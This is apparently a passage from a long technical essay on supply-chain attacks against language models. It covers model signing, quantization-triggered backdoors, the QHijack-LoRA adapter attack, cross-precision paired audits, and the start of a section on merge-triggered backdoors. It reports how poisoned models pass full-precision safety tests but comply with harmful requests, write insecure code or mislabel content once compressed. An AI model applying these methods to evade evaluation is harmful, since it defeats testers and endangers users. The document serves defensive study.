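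The objection is largely right for PoisonGPT. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B and the school had insisted on EleutherAI's signature, the altered copy would have failed verification without any safety test. Re-testing is therefore least necessary in the case that best fits the timing criterion. The school does have to insist on the right signer, because the owner of a lookalike account can sign files too. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore tells users to decide which identities they trust before they verify anything. The original publisher also has to sign, and not all do. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, while IBM offers signatures for its models but still calls the feature experimental.

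The objection is much weaker for fine-tunes and adapters that their makers publish openly, because there is no swap to expose. The Coalition for Secure AI says that anyone who fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model must sign the new version, so a malicious adapter can carry a valid signature from the person who made it. The signature identifies the publisher and shows that the file has not changed since signing, but not that anyone tested it. The Coalition says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and Google also concedes that signing leaves some questions about a model unanswered.

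Signing can still help with evaluation if testers sign their results. The Coalition for Secure AI describes signed claims of the form "model X has property P", where the property could be a benchmark score. If such a claim includes the hash of the tested file, users can compare that hash with the hash of the file they are about to run. A mismatch means that the testers ran a different file, which is what someone applying the timing criterion needs to know. For Gemma 4 31B, such a claim would have shown which file the safety testers ran.

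| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches a hash on its own download page | The download arrived intact | Whether the owner of the page altered the model |
| A trusted publisher's signature is valid | That publisher signed this exact file | Whether anyone tested it |
| A trusted tester's signed result includes the file's hash | The tester vouches for this result on this file | Whether the test covered the harmful behaviour |

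Few publishers offer the last of these. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) observes that developers rarely tie claims about a model's training and release cryptographically to the model file. It proposes a gate that checks the available claims before a model enters a trusted system, then admits it, blocks it or holds it for review. The design and an evaluation plan have been published, but no results. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the signing format that NVIDIA uses, also describes adding more information, such as training data and compliance details, as future work.

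Signed test results would have to identify everything that runs together. A base model and an adapter can each have a valid signature and a good test result even if nobody has tested the pair. Some components are harmful only in combination, and some adapters misbehave only on a quantized base. Even a matching hash doesn't show whether the test was adequate. A tester could truthfully sign a ToxiGen score for Mithril Security's altered model, and the school's history tutor would still tell students that Gagarin landed on the moon.

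## Models that turn harmful when quantized

An attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision and becomes harmful only when somebody quantizes it. Testers who examine the published file find nothing wrong, and its hash and signature remain valid because the attacker doesn't have to replace the file.

### Many models, one quantized copy

Suppose a quantization method stores weights in steps of s = 0.1. It divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and multiplies by the step again:

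Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

Dividing weights of 0.26 and 0.34 by a scale of 0.1 gives 2.6 and 3.4. Both round to 3, which becomes 0.3 when multiplied by the scale. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 ends up at this value, so many different full-precision models become the same quantized model.

Suppose a toy model adds up 1,000 weights and refuses a dangerous request if the total exceeds 320. In model A every weight is 0.34, so the total is 340 and it refuses. In model B every weight is 0.26, so the total is 260 and it complies. Quantization rounds every weight in both models to 0.3, so both quantized copies total 300 and comply. A tester can therefore correctly pass model A even though the quantized copy a user will make from it complies with dangerous requests.

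Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove the general point. For a model with d weights, the full-precision models that share its quantized copy fill a box with one side for each weight:

{W′ : Q(W′) = Q(W)} = [L₁, U₁] × [L₂, U₂] × … × [L_d, U_d]

The proof works by moving one weight that affects the output within the interval of values that quantize to the same number. The original model's output changes, but its quantized copy stays the same. This shows only that some difference is possible, perhaps a tiny one. Experiments are needed to show whether the box formed by all the weights' intervals can contain both a safe model and a dangerous one.

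In an ordinary model, rounding does little damage because the errors mostly cancel. If half the weights in the toy model were 0.34 and half 0.26, the total would be 300 before and after rounding. In model A, every error has the same sign, so the errors add up. Something similar seems to happen in real attacked models. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared attacked models with clean ones in three settings and found that rounding changed the internal outputs of the attacked models more, with the changes concentrated in fewer directions.

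### Simple rounding methods

*Exploiting LLM Quantization*, a 2024 paper by Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich, was the first to try this kind of attack on large language models. It targeted three methods that users often apply on their own machines: LLM.int8(), which stores most weights in 8 bits, and the 4-bit methods NF4 and FP4. The researchers prepared open models with roughly one to seven billion weights so that each would misbehave when quantized with any of the three. Depending on the experiment, the quantized model wrote code with security holes, refused harmless requests with plausible excuses, or inserted the name McDonald's into its answers.

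Some of their results are below. The last column gives the range over the three methods.

| Model | What they measured | Original model | Prepared model, full precision | Prepared model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b | Code with no detected vulnerability | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Phi-2 | Code with no detected vulnerability | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Gemma-2b | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
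| Gemma-2b | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.3% | 46.7–72.3% |

At full precision, three of the four attacked models in the code experiment wrote secure code more often than their originals did, so a user who compared security scores would have had a reason to choose the malicious version. Standard benchmarks showed little sign of the attack. Phi-2 originally solved 51% of a set of programming problems, then 49% after the attacker's preparation and 42–44% after quantization, a loss most users would attribute to compression. Phi-3-mini's earlier safety training did not protect it.

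An attacker can change the weights more in some models than in others. These methods set the step size from the largest weight in each block, so larger weights mean coarser steps and wider intervals. Phi-2's intervals were on average 1.7 times as wide as those of the smallest StarCoder model, and its secure-code rate fell by up to 80 percentage points, compared with 56 for StarCoder. Egashira and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the risk by training models to have smaller weights. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways.

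Whether re-testing catches an attack depends on the behaviour the attacker chose. Google DeepMind's safety tests of Gemma 4 looked for prohibited content and unjustified refusals. Similar tests on a quantized copy might catch the refusals, but they would probably miss the insecure code and the advertising. The secure-code scores come from test cases for the vulnerabilities the attacker had targeted, and a tester would have to think to check for those vulnerabilities.

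### GGUF and the volunteer who does the converting

Many people who run models at home use none of those three methods. They download a file in GGUF, the format used by Ollama and a similar program, llama.cpp. Its most popular compression methods, the k-quants, store each weight in roughly two to six bits. A k-quant searches for the step and offset that reproduce a small group of weights most closely, rather than simply taking the step from the largest weight, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. An attacker can't calculate the exact intervals, and users might have hoped that this would protect them.

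Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate intervals were good enough for the attack to work. They tested two small Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and prepared versions that misbehaved when quantized to any of nine k-quant formats. The original Llama model wrote secure code 71.5% of the time. The prepared version did so 100% of the time at full precision and 11–44% when quantized, depending on the format. Mentions of McDonald's rose from 0.9% of answers to between 24% and 86%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to between 21% and 32%, a weaker result but still enough to make an assistant very annoying to use.

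The researchers also prepared four models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. At full precision, these models complied with 0–15% of harmful requests, and the two Llama models complied less often than the originals. After 4-bit quantization, three of the four complied with more than 90% of the requests and the fourth with 75%. An ordinary safety test is more likely to find this behaviour than any other in these studies, provided that somebody runs the test on the quantized file.

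The GGUF attack also involves one more person than the 2024 scenario, in which the user quantizes the model. Conversion to a k-quant takes more computing, so a volunteer often does it once and uploads the results for everyone else. The attacker publishes a full-precision model, testers or benchmark sites evaluate it, an honest volunteer converts it, and users download the converted file. The users never handle the version that was tested, and the volunteer has no reason to suspect anything. Whoever uploaded the twelve compressed versions of Gemma 4 31B has the volunteer's role, though the original model comes from Google.

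### Outliers, and methods that had resisted

The 2025 attack only partly worked on other quantization methods. Egashira and colleagues tried it on GPTQ, a popular method that uses sample text to decide how to round. The share of a small Qwen model's code that was secure fell from 96% to 43%, but the model mentioned McDonald's in only about 1% of answers. A user could still have thought a more sophisticated method was a reasonable defence.

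*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, largely ended that hope. Its attacks exploit the way one very large weight can cause quantization to round nearby weights to zero. For example, a 4-bit method might store whole numbers from −7 to 7 and multiply them by a step size. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and 0.26 becomes 0.3. If the block also contains a weight of 7.0, the step has to be 1.0, so 0.26 and 0.34 both become zero and whatever they contributed to the model's behaviour is lost. The paper reports high success rates in three attack scenarios against GPTQ, against AWQ, another widely used method, and against GGUF's I-quants, which also use sample text.

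Seo and colleagues later quantized some of the released models from that work, including a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights, using the simpler 8-bit and 4-bit methods. The models showed none of the planted behaviour at 16 bits, but showed it 68% of the time on average after quantization. That average covers only the eight configurations in which the attack worked, so it measures how severe successful attacks are, not how often attacks succeed. It also does not cover AWQ, GPTQ or I-quants.

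Other groups have made the attack on simple rounding stronger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 86% for refusals, 98% for harmful requests and 92% for advertising. But a stronger attack can be easier to detect. When Seo and colleagues reproduced this attack on a small Gemma model, one version already complied with 67% of harmful requests at full precision, so an ordinary safety test before quantization would have caught it.

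The harm can also be much more specific than advertising. Dardini and colleagues prepared English-to-Ukrainian translation models that swap friend and foe in military messages, so that "enemy confirmed" becomes "ally confirmed". They measured no swaps at 16 bits and a swap rate of up to 85% after quantization. They generated their test messages with another language model, and the regular wording may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be with real radio traffic. How well an attack carried over from one quantization method to another depended on the method and the model as well as the number of bits. A clean test of one 4-bit copy is therefore poor evidence that a 4-bit copy made with a different method is safe.

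### When the user fine-tunes the model first

Many users train a downloaded model on their own examples before they quantize it. This often disrupts the attack, which depends on a delicate arrangement of weights. In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (ICLR, 2025), Dong, Li and Guo looked for a version of the attack that would survive such training.

They worked with three chat models that already refused harmful requests: InternLM2-Chat-1.8b, Gemma-1.1-2b and Llama-2-7b. The prepared versions complied with 0–6% of such requests at full precision and 90–97% after quantization. Quantization alone did not cause the increase, since 8-bit copies of the original models complied with no more than 7%. The prepared models, once quantized, still complied at least 95% of the time when safety instructions and example answers were added to the prompt.

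Dong and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the prepared models on a public set of harmless instructions, either Alpaca or Dolly, and quantized them. For comparison, they did the same with models prepared by the 2024 method.

| Model and training set | 2024 attack, after fine-tuning and quantization | Durable attack, after fine-tuning and quantization |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Chat-1.8b, Alpaca | 29% | 65% |
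| InternLM2-Chat-1.8b, Dolly | 16% | 41% |
| Gemma-1.1-2b, Alpaca | 13% | 53% |
| Gemma-1.1-2b, Dolly | 15% | 56% |

All of these started above 90%, so the planted behaviour is only relatively durable. How much of it survives also depends on how long the user trains. In a separate run on InternLM, compliance fell from 92% to 78% after one pass through the Alpaca data, to 24% after two and to 11% after five. Heavy fine-tuning may remove most of the planted behaviour, but users can't rely on brief training to do so.

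These results matter for the timing criterion because they involve a second innocent modification between the attack and the harm. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model, tests the result at full precision and then quantizes it. This is more careful than relying on the publisher's scores, as many companies do. In the experiment, such a test would have shown compliance of 10–17%, which is somewhat higher than before fine-tuning and might have led a careful tester to ask why. The quantized model would have complied with roughly half of the requests. The company's test counts as the last evaluation, but it would have missed this increase because it was run before quantization.

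### Defences, most of which change the weights again

The simplest defence is to add random noise to every weight before quantizing, which may push a weight that the attacker placed just on one side of a boundary over to the other. Egashira and colleagues tried this in 2024 on the Phi-2 model that wrote insecure code. Without noise, its 8-bit copy wrote secure code 18.5% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 raised that to 33%, and 0.001 raised it to 97.5% with no loss on the programming problems. At 0.01 the code stayed secure, but the model solved only 14% of the problems.

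A user therefore needs to know the right amount of noise, which varies between models. In the 2025 GGUF experiments, 0.001 suited one of the Qwen models, while Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001 and began to deteriorate at 0.001. The researchers found these values by measuring how well each one stopped an attack they had built themselves. A user who doesn't know whether a model has a planted behaviour, or which one, can't tune the noise this way.

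Seo and colleagues designed ReQOR for that user. It runs 50 harmless prompts, compares the output of each part of the model under the original and quantized weights, and adds a correction that restores the original output where the two differ most. In most tests of three older attacks, the full correction kept the planted behaviour below 4%, and the highest average was 11%. A smaller correction, which takes about 3% more memory, was slightly less effective. The outlier attack still succeeded 59% of the time against noise. It succeeded 69% of the time against QuantGuard, a defence that adjusts the direction in which weights round, which was no better than using no defence. ReQOR cut the rate to 0.3%, or 7% with the smaller correction.

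This is the best result so far, but nobody has yet tested ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it. Seo and colleagues point out that such an attacker might prepare a model whose rounding errors hardly show on harmless prompts. The method also takes the full-precision model as its standard of good behaviour, so it can undo what quantization activated but would restore any fault the full-precision model already had.

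All these defences modify the model. Noise changes the weights before rounding, and ReQOR's correction has the same mathematical form as an adapter. Under the timing criterion, a repaired copy is another untested derivative, even though the person repairing it means well. A user who has applied noise or a correction should test the result, partly because Egashira and colleagues warn that noise may have effects that benchmarks don't show. Their first recommendation was to test quantized models before use. They also asked sites such as Hugging Face to test the models they host, and noted in 2024 that no popular site did.

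### A change planted before the test

In the ICML summary of the GGUF paper, Egashira and colleagues imagine a typical user who tries a full-precision model, decides it is safe and useful, and then quantizes it for a smaller device.

As with the content-moderation adapter, a rule limited to malicious modifications after the last evaluation misses this attack, but a rule covering any attack that depends on a later modification includes it. A definition needs to cover this case because the ETH Zurich attacks and those of Dong, Song and Dardini and their colleagues all work this way.

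"Depends" needs some care, however. Nearly every model that people run at home goes through quantization after its developer's tests. If it were enough for a modification to come between the test and the harm, the stage would take in PoisonGPT's false moon landing and every ordinary backdoor as soon as someone compressed the file. The modification has to make the difference. One way to check is to measure the rate of harmful behaviour, h, on the same inputs before and after:

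D = h(Q(W)) − h(W)

For the prepared StarCoder-3b, h is the share of code with a detected vulnerability. It rises from 17.4% to as much as 97.2%, so D is about 80 percentage points. For an ordinary backdoor that survives compression, D is close to zero if the inputs include the secret phrase, because the phrase works both before and after compression. Rounding can weaken safety behaviour without any attacker, so a clean model is needed as a baseline. In Dong and colleagues' tests, D was zero for 8-bit copies of the original models and 89 to 94 points for copies of the prepared ones.

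D will sometimes be middling, as in the reproduced Gemma attack with 67% compliance at full precision. No cutoff separates attacks that depend on quantization from those that quantization only helps. This doesn't matter much in practice, because a model that fails so badly before quantization shouldn't have passed its safety test.

### The case for calling it poisoning

Many security people would class these attacks under training, because the attacker trains the behaviour into the model on examples chosen for the purpose, and everything after that is routine. NIST's "model poisoning" category would fit, and the workshop listing of the 2024 paper has "poisoning" among its keywords. Song and colleagues, in reviewing earlier work, list content injection and over-refusal as data poisoning. This label also has an advantage over the timing criterion, because it stays the same no matter who tests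 the model afterwards or in what format.

It also directs attention to the person at fault. If a hospital's quantized model starts giving dangerous answers, an investigator who looks only at what happened after the last test will find an engineer who followed the instructions. Whoever published the model is to blame, and downloading from a more trustworthy publisher might have been the best protection.

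Poisoning in the narrower sense fits less well. In data poisoning, an attacker slips bad examples into a training set that someone else trains on. Here the attacker does the training, and the victim need not train anything. Egashira and colleagues explicitly distinguished their attack from both poisoning and jailbreaking in their 2024 paper, despite what its keywords suggest. In 2025 they described it as a kind of backdoor triggered by quantization itself.

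The usual defences against poisoning are poorly suited to these attacks. Better test inputs may not help, because the harmful behaviour is largely absent from the full-precision model. Dong and colleagues tested their prepared Llama model at full precision with PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly rewords a harmful request until the model complies, and it failed on all 50 requests. Plain requests to the quantized copy succeeded about 95% of the time. Earlier work on small image classifiers, cited by Egashira and colleagues, found that standard backdoor detectors had trouble with models of this kind.

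A good incident record would include both when the attacker planted the change and which later step made it harmful. If a taxonomy allows only one label, the timing criterion is more useful to whoever has to approve the model, because it identifies the quantized copy as the one to test. The label "poisoning" would lead them to investigate who trained the model, which is worth knowing but often impossible to establish when the model comes from a stranger.

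Using poisoning as the criterion also separates attacks that look identical to the victim. Li and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model's weights from attacks on the quantization process, in which a compromised tool rounds weights in the wrong direction or inserts a backdoor. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack of the second kind. In such a case, the developer may be honest and the full-precision model and its training clean. The malicious change comes after the test, so even the literal reading of the timing rule includes it. As with an attack on the weights, the user has a good test result for the original and a bad quantized copy, and would discover the problem by testing that copy.

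## QHijack-LoRA: an adapter tested in one precision and run in another

In the ETH Zurich attacks, the attacker publishes a whole model and so controls every weight that the user later quantizes. A November 2026 study by Li and colleagues shows that controlling a small adapter is enough. In their attack, which they call QHijack-LoRA, the moderation adapter passes a test at full precision and misbehaves once the company quantizes the base model. The attacker knows which public base model the victim uses and which quantization methods are common, but not which method the victim will choose, and cannot alter the base model, the victim's software or the inputs.

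Running an adapter on a quantized base is ordinary practice. vLLM's *LoRA With Quantization Inference*, an official example for a popular program that serves models, loads adapters onto bases quantized in three ways. Ollama's *Importing a Model* recommends non-quantized adapters and gives a single command for quantizing a full-precision model. Its instructions for adapters end with "test the model", but the command that follows only starts the model, and its instructions for quantizing include no test.

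### Three adapters that make decisions

Each adapter in the study makes one decision that other software acts on. The moderation adapter labels a user's message, and a filter admits or blocks the message based on that label. The finance adapter labels the sentiment of financial text for a system that might be monitoring risk. The third adapter chooses which function a program should run. Li and colleagues started from benign adapters that other people had published for these tasks and made a malicious version of each.

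Each malicious adapter targets one kind of input, on which it is meant to give the attacker's decision once the base model is quantized. In the moderation task, the target is requests about a restricted subject, such as controlled drugs. The adapter is meant to work normally on other inputs. Its answers always have the right format, so they don't cause errors in the software that receives them.

Li and colleagues prepared the adapters against five 4-bit methods: NF4, FP4, AWQ, GPTQ and plain rounding to the nearest value. They then tested them on nine configurations they had not used in preparation. For plain rounding, they changed how many weights share a step size, and for AWQ and GPTQ, they changed the sample text that guides the rounding. The table shows how often the attacker's decision appeared on target inputs.

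| Task and base model | Attacker's change | Full precision | Five methods used in preparation | Nine unseen configurations | Honest adapter, same five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation, Llama-3.1-8B | unsafe → safe | 7% | 48–94% | 25–94% | 7–10% |
| Finance, Mistral-7B | negative → neutral | 1% | 94–100% | 39–100% | 0–4% |
| Function choice, Qwen3-4B | right function → another | 0% | 88–98% | 33–96% | 0% |

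Under NF4, for example, the malicious moderation adapter wrongly labelled 70.67% of target requests as safe, up from 7.33% at full precision. The honest adapter's rate rose from 7.33% to 7.67%. Quantization alone therefore accounts for about a third of a percentage point of the malicious adapter's increase, and the attacker's preparation accounts for the other 63 points.

A company that tested both moderation adapters at full precision might well have chosen the malicious one. The two adapters made the same share of mistakes on the target requests, and on the remaining inputs the malicious one had the higher F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms (91.24% against 88.19%). The overall size of their weights hardly differed either. For comparison, Li and colleagues built an ordinary backdoored adapter that misbehaves in any precision. It called 94% of the target requests safe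 at full precision, which almost any test of those requests would have revealed.

The attack is less reliable when the victim uses a configuration the attacker did not prepare for. Changing the sample text made almost no difference under AWQ, but under GPTQ it cut the success rate for function choice from 97% to as little as 33%. In six trials with other 4-bit tools, including GGUF, the rate was between 40% and 78%. With 8-bit quantization it was only 12–16%. Even in the weakest 4-bit result for moderation, a filter would admit about a quarter of the requests it was supposed to block.

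The result also depends on whether the company merges the adapter into the base before quantizing, which gives Q(W + BA) instead of Q(W) + BA. Under AWQ, merging first cut the attack's success rate to 19% in moderation and under 2% in function choice. Under plain rounding, function choice was still wrong 98% of the time. Merging first is therefore not a reliable defence, and testing one order gives only weak evidence about the other.

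### How the paired audit works

Li and colleagues propose a test that compares the adapter with itself in the two precisions. They call it a cross-precision paired audit. The company needs a set of inputs with known correct answers, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the inputs into groups, for instance by correct answer, and set a tolerance δ for each group.
2. Run every input through the adapter on the full-precision base and again on the quantized base, with the same prompts and settings.
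3. Mark each input whose decision was acceptable at full precision and is unacceptable after quantization. A missing or garbled answer counts as unacceptable.
4. For each group c, divide the number of marked inputs by the size of the group:

H_c = (harmful changes in group c) / (inputs in group c)

5. Reject the combination if H_c is greater than δ_c in any group.

Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled inputs, and 50 of them ask about controlled drugs. After quantization, 35 of those 50 change from "unsafe" to "safe", and nothing else gets worse. H for the drug group is 35/50, or 70%, which is far above any sensible tolerance. Over the whole set, the same 35 changes are only 3.5%, which a company might accept if it expects to lose a few points to compression. If quantization also corrected 35 mistakes elsewhere, the overall accuracy wouldn't change.

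Gains and losses cancel in practice, even without an attacker. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points, yet in each model roughly a thousand answers went from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit computation, recommends counting the newly wrong answers separately, on the grounds that a corrected answer is often a borderline mistake that rounding happened to push the right way, while a newly wrong one shows that the model has lost an ability. The paired audit follows the same rule and gives no credit for corrections.

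A tolerance of zero would reject nearly every quantized model, but harmless changes follow a pattern. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that they cluster on questions where the original model had low confidence. In one of its two models, the original gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and these accounted for 86–90% of the decisions that changed in the two 4-bit versions. One of those versions changed 11 answers among the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. Reversals on clear-cut requests should therefore worry a tester more than the same number on borderline ones. The audit looks only at decisions, so it would be useful to check the original's confidence too, but an attacker could partly defeat this check. In function choice, the malicious adapter's preference for the right answer was already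 weaker at full precision, so its reversals might also look like borderline cases.

### Detection, and what the audit can miss

Li and colleagues ran the audit with 60 inputs per group on 100 batches for each of the 15 combinations of task and method. It rejected the malicious adapter in every batch for 14 combinations and in 99% of batches for the other, moderation under GPTQ. Under AWQ, it wrongly rejected the honest adapter in 4% of finance batches and 1% of function-choice batches. It never did so in the other 13 combinations. For moderation, the audit requires running 120 labelled inputs twice each, which takes little compute compared with serving a model.

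These results are excellent, but they depend on how the tester groups the inputs. In moderation there were only two groups, "safe" and "unsafe", with a tolerance of 12.5%. With 60 inputs, the audit rejects at eight harmful changes. NVIDIA, which published the honest moderation adapter, lists 23 categories of unsafe content for it, from violence to copyright. If a tester spread 60 unsafe inputs evenly over those categories, each would get two or three. An attack confined to one category could then succeed every time and still pass. The high detection rate suggests that targeted requests were common among the test inputs, or that the malicious adapter also misjudged other unsafe content. The study's figures don't show which, because its non-target inputs for moderation were all safe.

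Fixing this requires treating every category that matters as its own group. At 60 inputs per category, the unsafe categories alone need 1,380 correctly labelled inputs. A tester who doesn't know the attacker's target has no obvious way to reduce that number.

For finance and function choice, the audit used a very loose tolerance of 50%, rejecting an adapter only if more than half of a group went wrong. The reason may be that ordinary quantization can do a lot of damage in these tasks. The clean finance adapter's F1 score fell from 96% to 79% under both AWQ and plain rounding. Li and colleagues reported audit results only for the five methods that the attacker had prepared for, where the attack was strongest. In four of the 18 configurations for these two tasks that the attacker had not prepared for, the attack succeeded less than half the time. An audit with the same tolerance would probably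 have passed those adapters, including one that sent a third of the targeted requests to the wrong function. An attacker who expected a 50% tolerance could also design the attack to stay below it.

The audit isn't a complete safety test either. It counts only decisions that were acceptable at full precision, so the ordinary backdoored adapter would pass, even though it was wrong on 94% of the target requests before and after quantization. A company has to check the error rate at each precision as well as the change between them. The method also needs decisions that a program can mark right or wrong. Moderation labels and function names suit it, while advice to a patient or a page of code would need a much more complicated grader.

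Passing the audit clears only one configuration, and Li and colleagues tell the company to repeat the audit when the configuration changes. The label "4-bit" is too vague to identify a configuration. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to serving models, lists what a tester must record to identify a quantized model, including the method, the sample text, the layers left uncompressed, the software version and the hardware. It recommends approving the model only for the combination the tester measured.

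If the audit rejects an adapter from a stranger, it is usually sensible to discard it. Li and colleagues also tried three repairs. Retraining the adapter on the quantized base, with up to 256 trusted examples, worked best. It cut the attack's average success rate from 75% to 6% in moderation, from 99% to under 1% in finance and from 94% to zero in function choice. The company must repeat the retraining for each configuration. Halving the adapter's strength worked nearly as well in moderation and function choice, but in finance the attack still succeeded 30% of the time and the F1 score fell from 87% to 66%. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights helped very little.

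### The publisher's, the hosting site's and the company's tests

Several people may check an adapter before it runs, and how the attack is classed depends on which check counts as the last evaluation.

The publisher usually tests first. NVIDIA reports that its moderation adapter met its quality standards, and advises developers to check that it suits their own industry and use. A malicious publisher could also post accurate test results, and anyone who repeated the full-precision tests would get the same good scores. If a company relies on those scores and then quantizes the base model, the publisher's test is the last evaluation and the attack belongs to the stage.

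According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hosting site scans every file for malware whenever somebody uploads a change. Its *Third-party scanner* page describes another scanner, from the security company JFrog, that checks any code inside a model file for signs of malicious use. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service that works with Hugging Face, describes tools for finding dangerous code and files that are unsafe to load. A QHijack adapter would probably pass all of these checks because it is a normal adapter file and the harm is in its weights.

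A malware scan shouldn't count as the last evaluation, even if the site's "ok" badge reassures users. It doesn't measure the adapter's decisions, so quantization can't make its result out of date. The file is still free of malicious code after the company compresses the base. A hosting site could run behavioural tests, and Li and colleagues include the platform among the defenders who might screen adapters. But the site would have to guess how each user will quantize the base. Testing on a few popular quantized versions would catch many attacks but leave the user's own configuration unchecked.

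The company that installs the adapter is in the best position to test it, since it can find out exactly what it will run. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to test what they release and organisations to test a system before they deploy it. Both must also re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. These rules forbid relying on the publisher's scores alone, but they don't clearly forbid the mistake in the QHijack case, where the company tested before deployment but only at full precision. A strict reader could answer that the company deployed the quantized system and never tested it. The standard would be clearer if it required testing after the last change to the weights.

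*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that test conditions match actual use as far as is practical. This advice is mainly for capability tests, and the document leaves deliberate attempts to break safeguards to other documents. But the advice applies at least as strongly to a moderation filter that will run on a compressed base model.

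In practice, people are probably less careful. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes people downloading adapters, merging them with base models and deploying the result, often after only a quick sanity check. The paper mentions this as background, without a survey to support it, so it is uncertain how common the practice is.

If the company tests the final configuration, no modification follows the last evaluation, so the attack no longer belongs to this stage, as when the hospital tested its own 4-bit copy. The test will most likely catch the attack. If the tester includes too few requests about drugs and approves the adapter, the attack is like an ordinary backdoor that a tester missed. This change of class is reasonable because the remedy changes too. A company that tested the wrong precision needs to repeat its test on the quantized base, while one that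 tested the right combination with poor inputs needs better inputs.

"Final configuration" has to cover more than the weights. A running model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has already read, and operators sometimes compress this cache to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) warns that a provider who does this could serve a model that passes standard evaluations but has become less safe. The effect varies and was close to zero on Llama 3.1 at 4 bits. Since the weights stay the same, the timing criterion as worded leaves this case out. A company that tests the complete running system would cover this case whether or not the criterion does.

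Some users can't find out what the final configuration is. A company that rents a model over the internet sees only the text it returns, while the provider chooses the precision and can change it later. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that users had no generally reliable software method for detecting a provider determined to hide that it had substituted another model. A later method, *API-TAIL* (2026), detects some substitutions from the returned text alone, even when only one response in ten comes from the substitute. In 13 of 16 settings it did so at least 69% of the time, and it raised false alarms on honest services no more than 7% of the time. However, it is designed to detect a different model, and it deliberately allows for the various ways in which honest providers run the same one. The renting company can still test the decisions it receives today, but only the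 provider can say whether the configuration will stay the same, so the provider has to repeat the test when it changes the precision, or at least tell its customers.

### An attack whose class depends on the victim

Suppose a newspaper, a games forum and a school install the same malicious moderation adapter on the same quantized base. The newspaper tested the adapter at full precision. The forum tested it on the quantized base, but with too few requests about drugs to detect the attack. The school neither tested it nor relied on anyone else's results. All three filters now let through the same prohibited requests, but under the timing criterion only the attack on the newspaper belongs to the stage.

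This is a serious objection. The attacker did the same thing in each case and may not know that the three victims exist. An analyst who has only the adapter file can't assign it to a stage without asking each victim about its testing. The school's case is especially awkward because the school was the least careful victim, yet it falls outside a category meant to draw attention to missing tests.

The usual reply is that any flaw defined by a check depends on whether the defender made the check, as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw does. MITRE's "most basic advice" for that flaw is not to perform a check before the use. MITRE adds that this does not solve the underlying problem but does limit the false sense of security that the check gives. A programmer who followed the advice would remove the flaw as MITRE defines it, but the program would be no safer. Similarly, the school has no outdated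 test result to mislead it, but it still needs a first test, whereas the newspaper needs to repeat its test.

The reply shows that such a category can be coherent and useful, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. MITRE's list classifies weaknesses in products, and the check is part of the product. Anybody with the source code can see that the program calls access() before fopen(), and MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective for finding some of these flaws. A company's safety test, by contrast, is a past event, and there may be no record of which precision the testers used. The comparison therefore supports using timing to classify what went wrong in a particular deployment more than it supports treating timing as a property of the attack.

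On the target inputs, the adapter gives the correct decision with W and the attacker's decision with Q(W), regardless of users' testing habits. An analyst can measure this difference without knowing who the victims are, and can include it in a public warning about the file. The newspaper's incident record should add that the newspaper's last test used W, which shows that it needs to repeat the test on the quantized base. The forum has already tested on the quantized base and needs to test more requests about drugs.

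## TrojanMerge: models that are safe alone and harmful when merged

A tester can expose the malicious moderation adapter by running that one file on a quantized base. Merging allows an attack that can't be found by testing each file alone. The attacker publishes two models that each refuse most harmful requests, but a user who merges them gets a model that complies.

### Task arithmetic and TIES

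Task arithmetic merges models by adding a share of each tuned model's difference from the base model to the base. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the name "task vector" for that difference. In the earlier example with the medical and coding models, both shares were one half, which gave the average of the two models. If both shares are 1, the merged model gets all the changes from both.

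Plain addition works badly when fine-tuning has moved the same weight in opposite directions in two models. TIES, a popular alternative, first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. If the changes to a weight in three models are +0.06, +0.04 and −0.03, TIES averages the two positive changes to get +0.05, while plain addition gives +0.07. Neither method checks how a change affects the model's behaviour.

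In a toy example, a harmful component in a model's weights has no effect up to a strength of 1, but above that the model stops refusing dangerous requests. The base model has none of this component.

| Toy model | Strength of the component | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | Passes |
| Model B | 0.7 | Passes |
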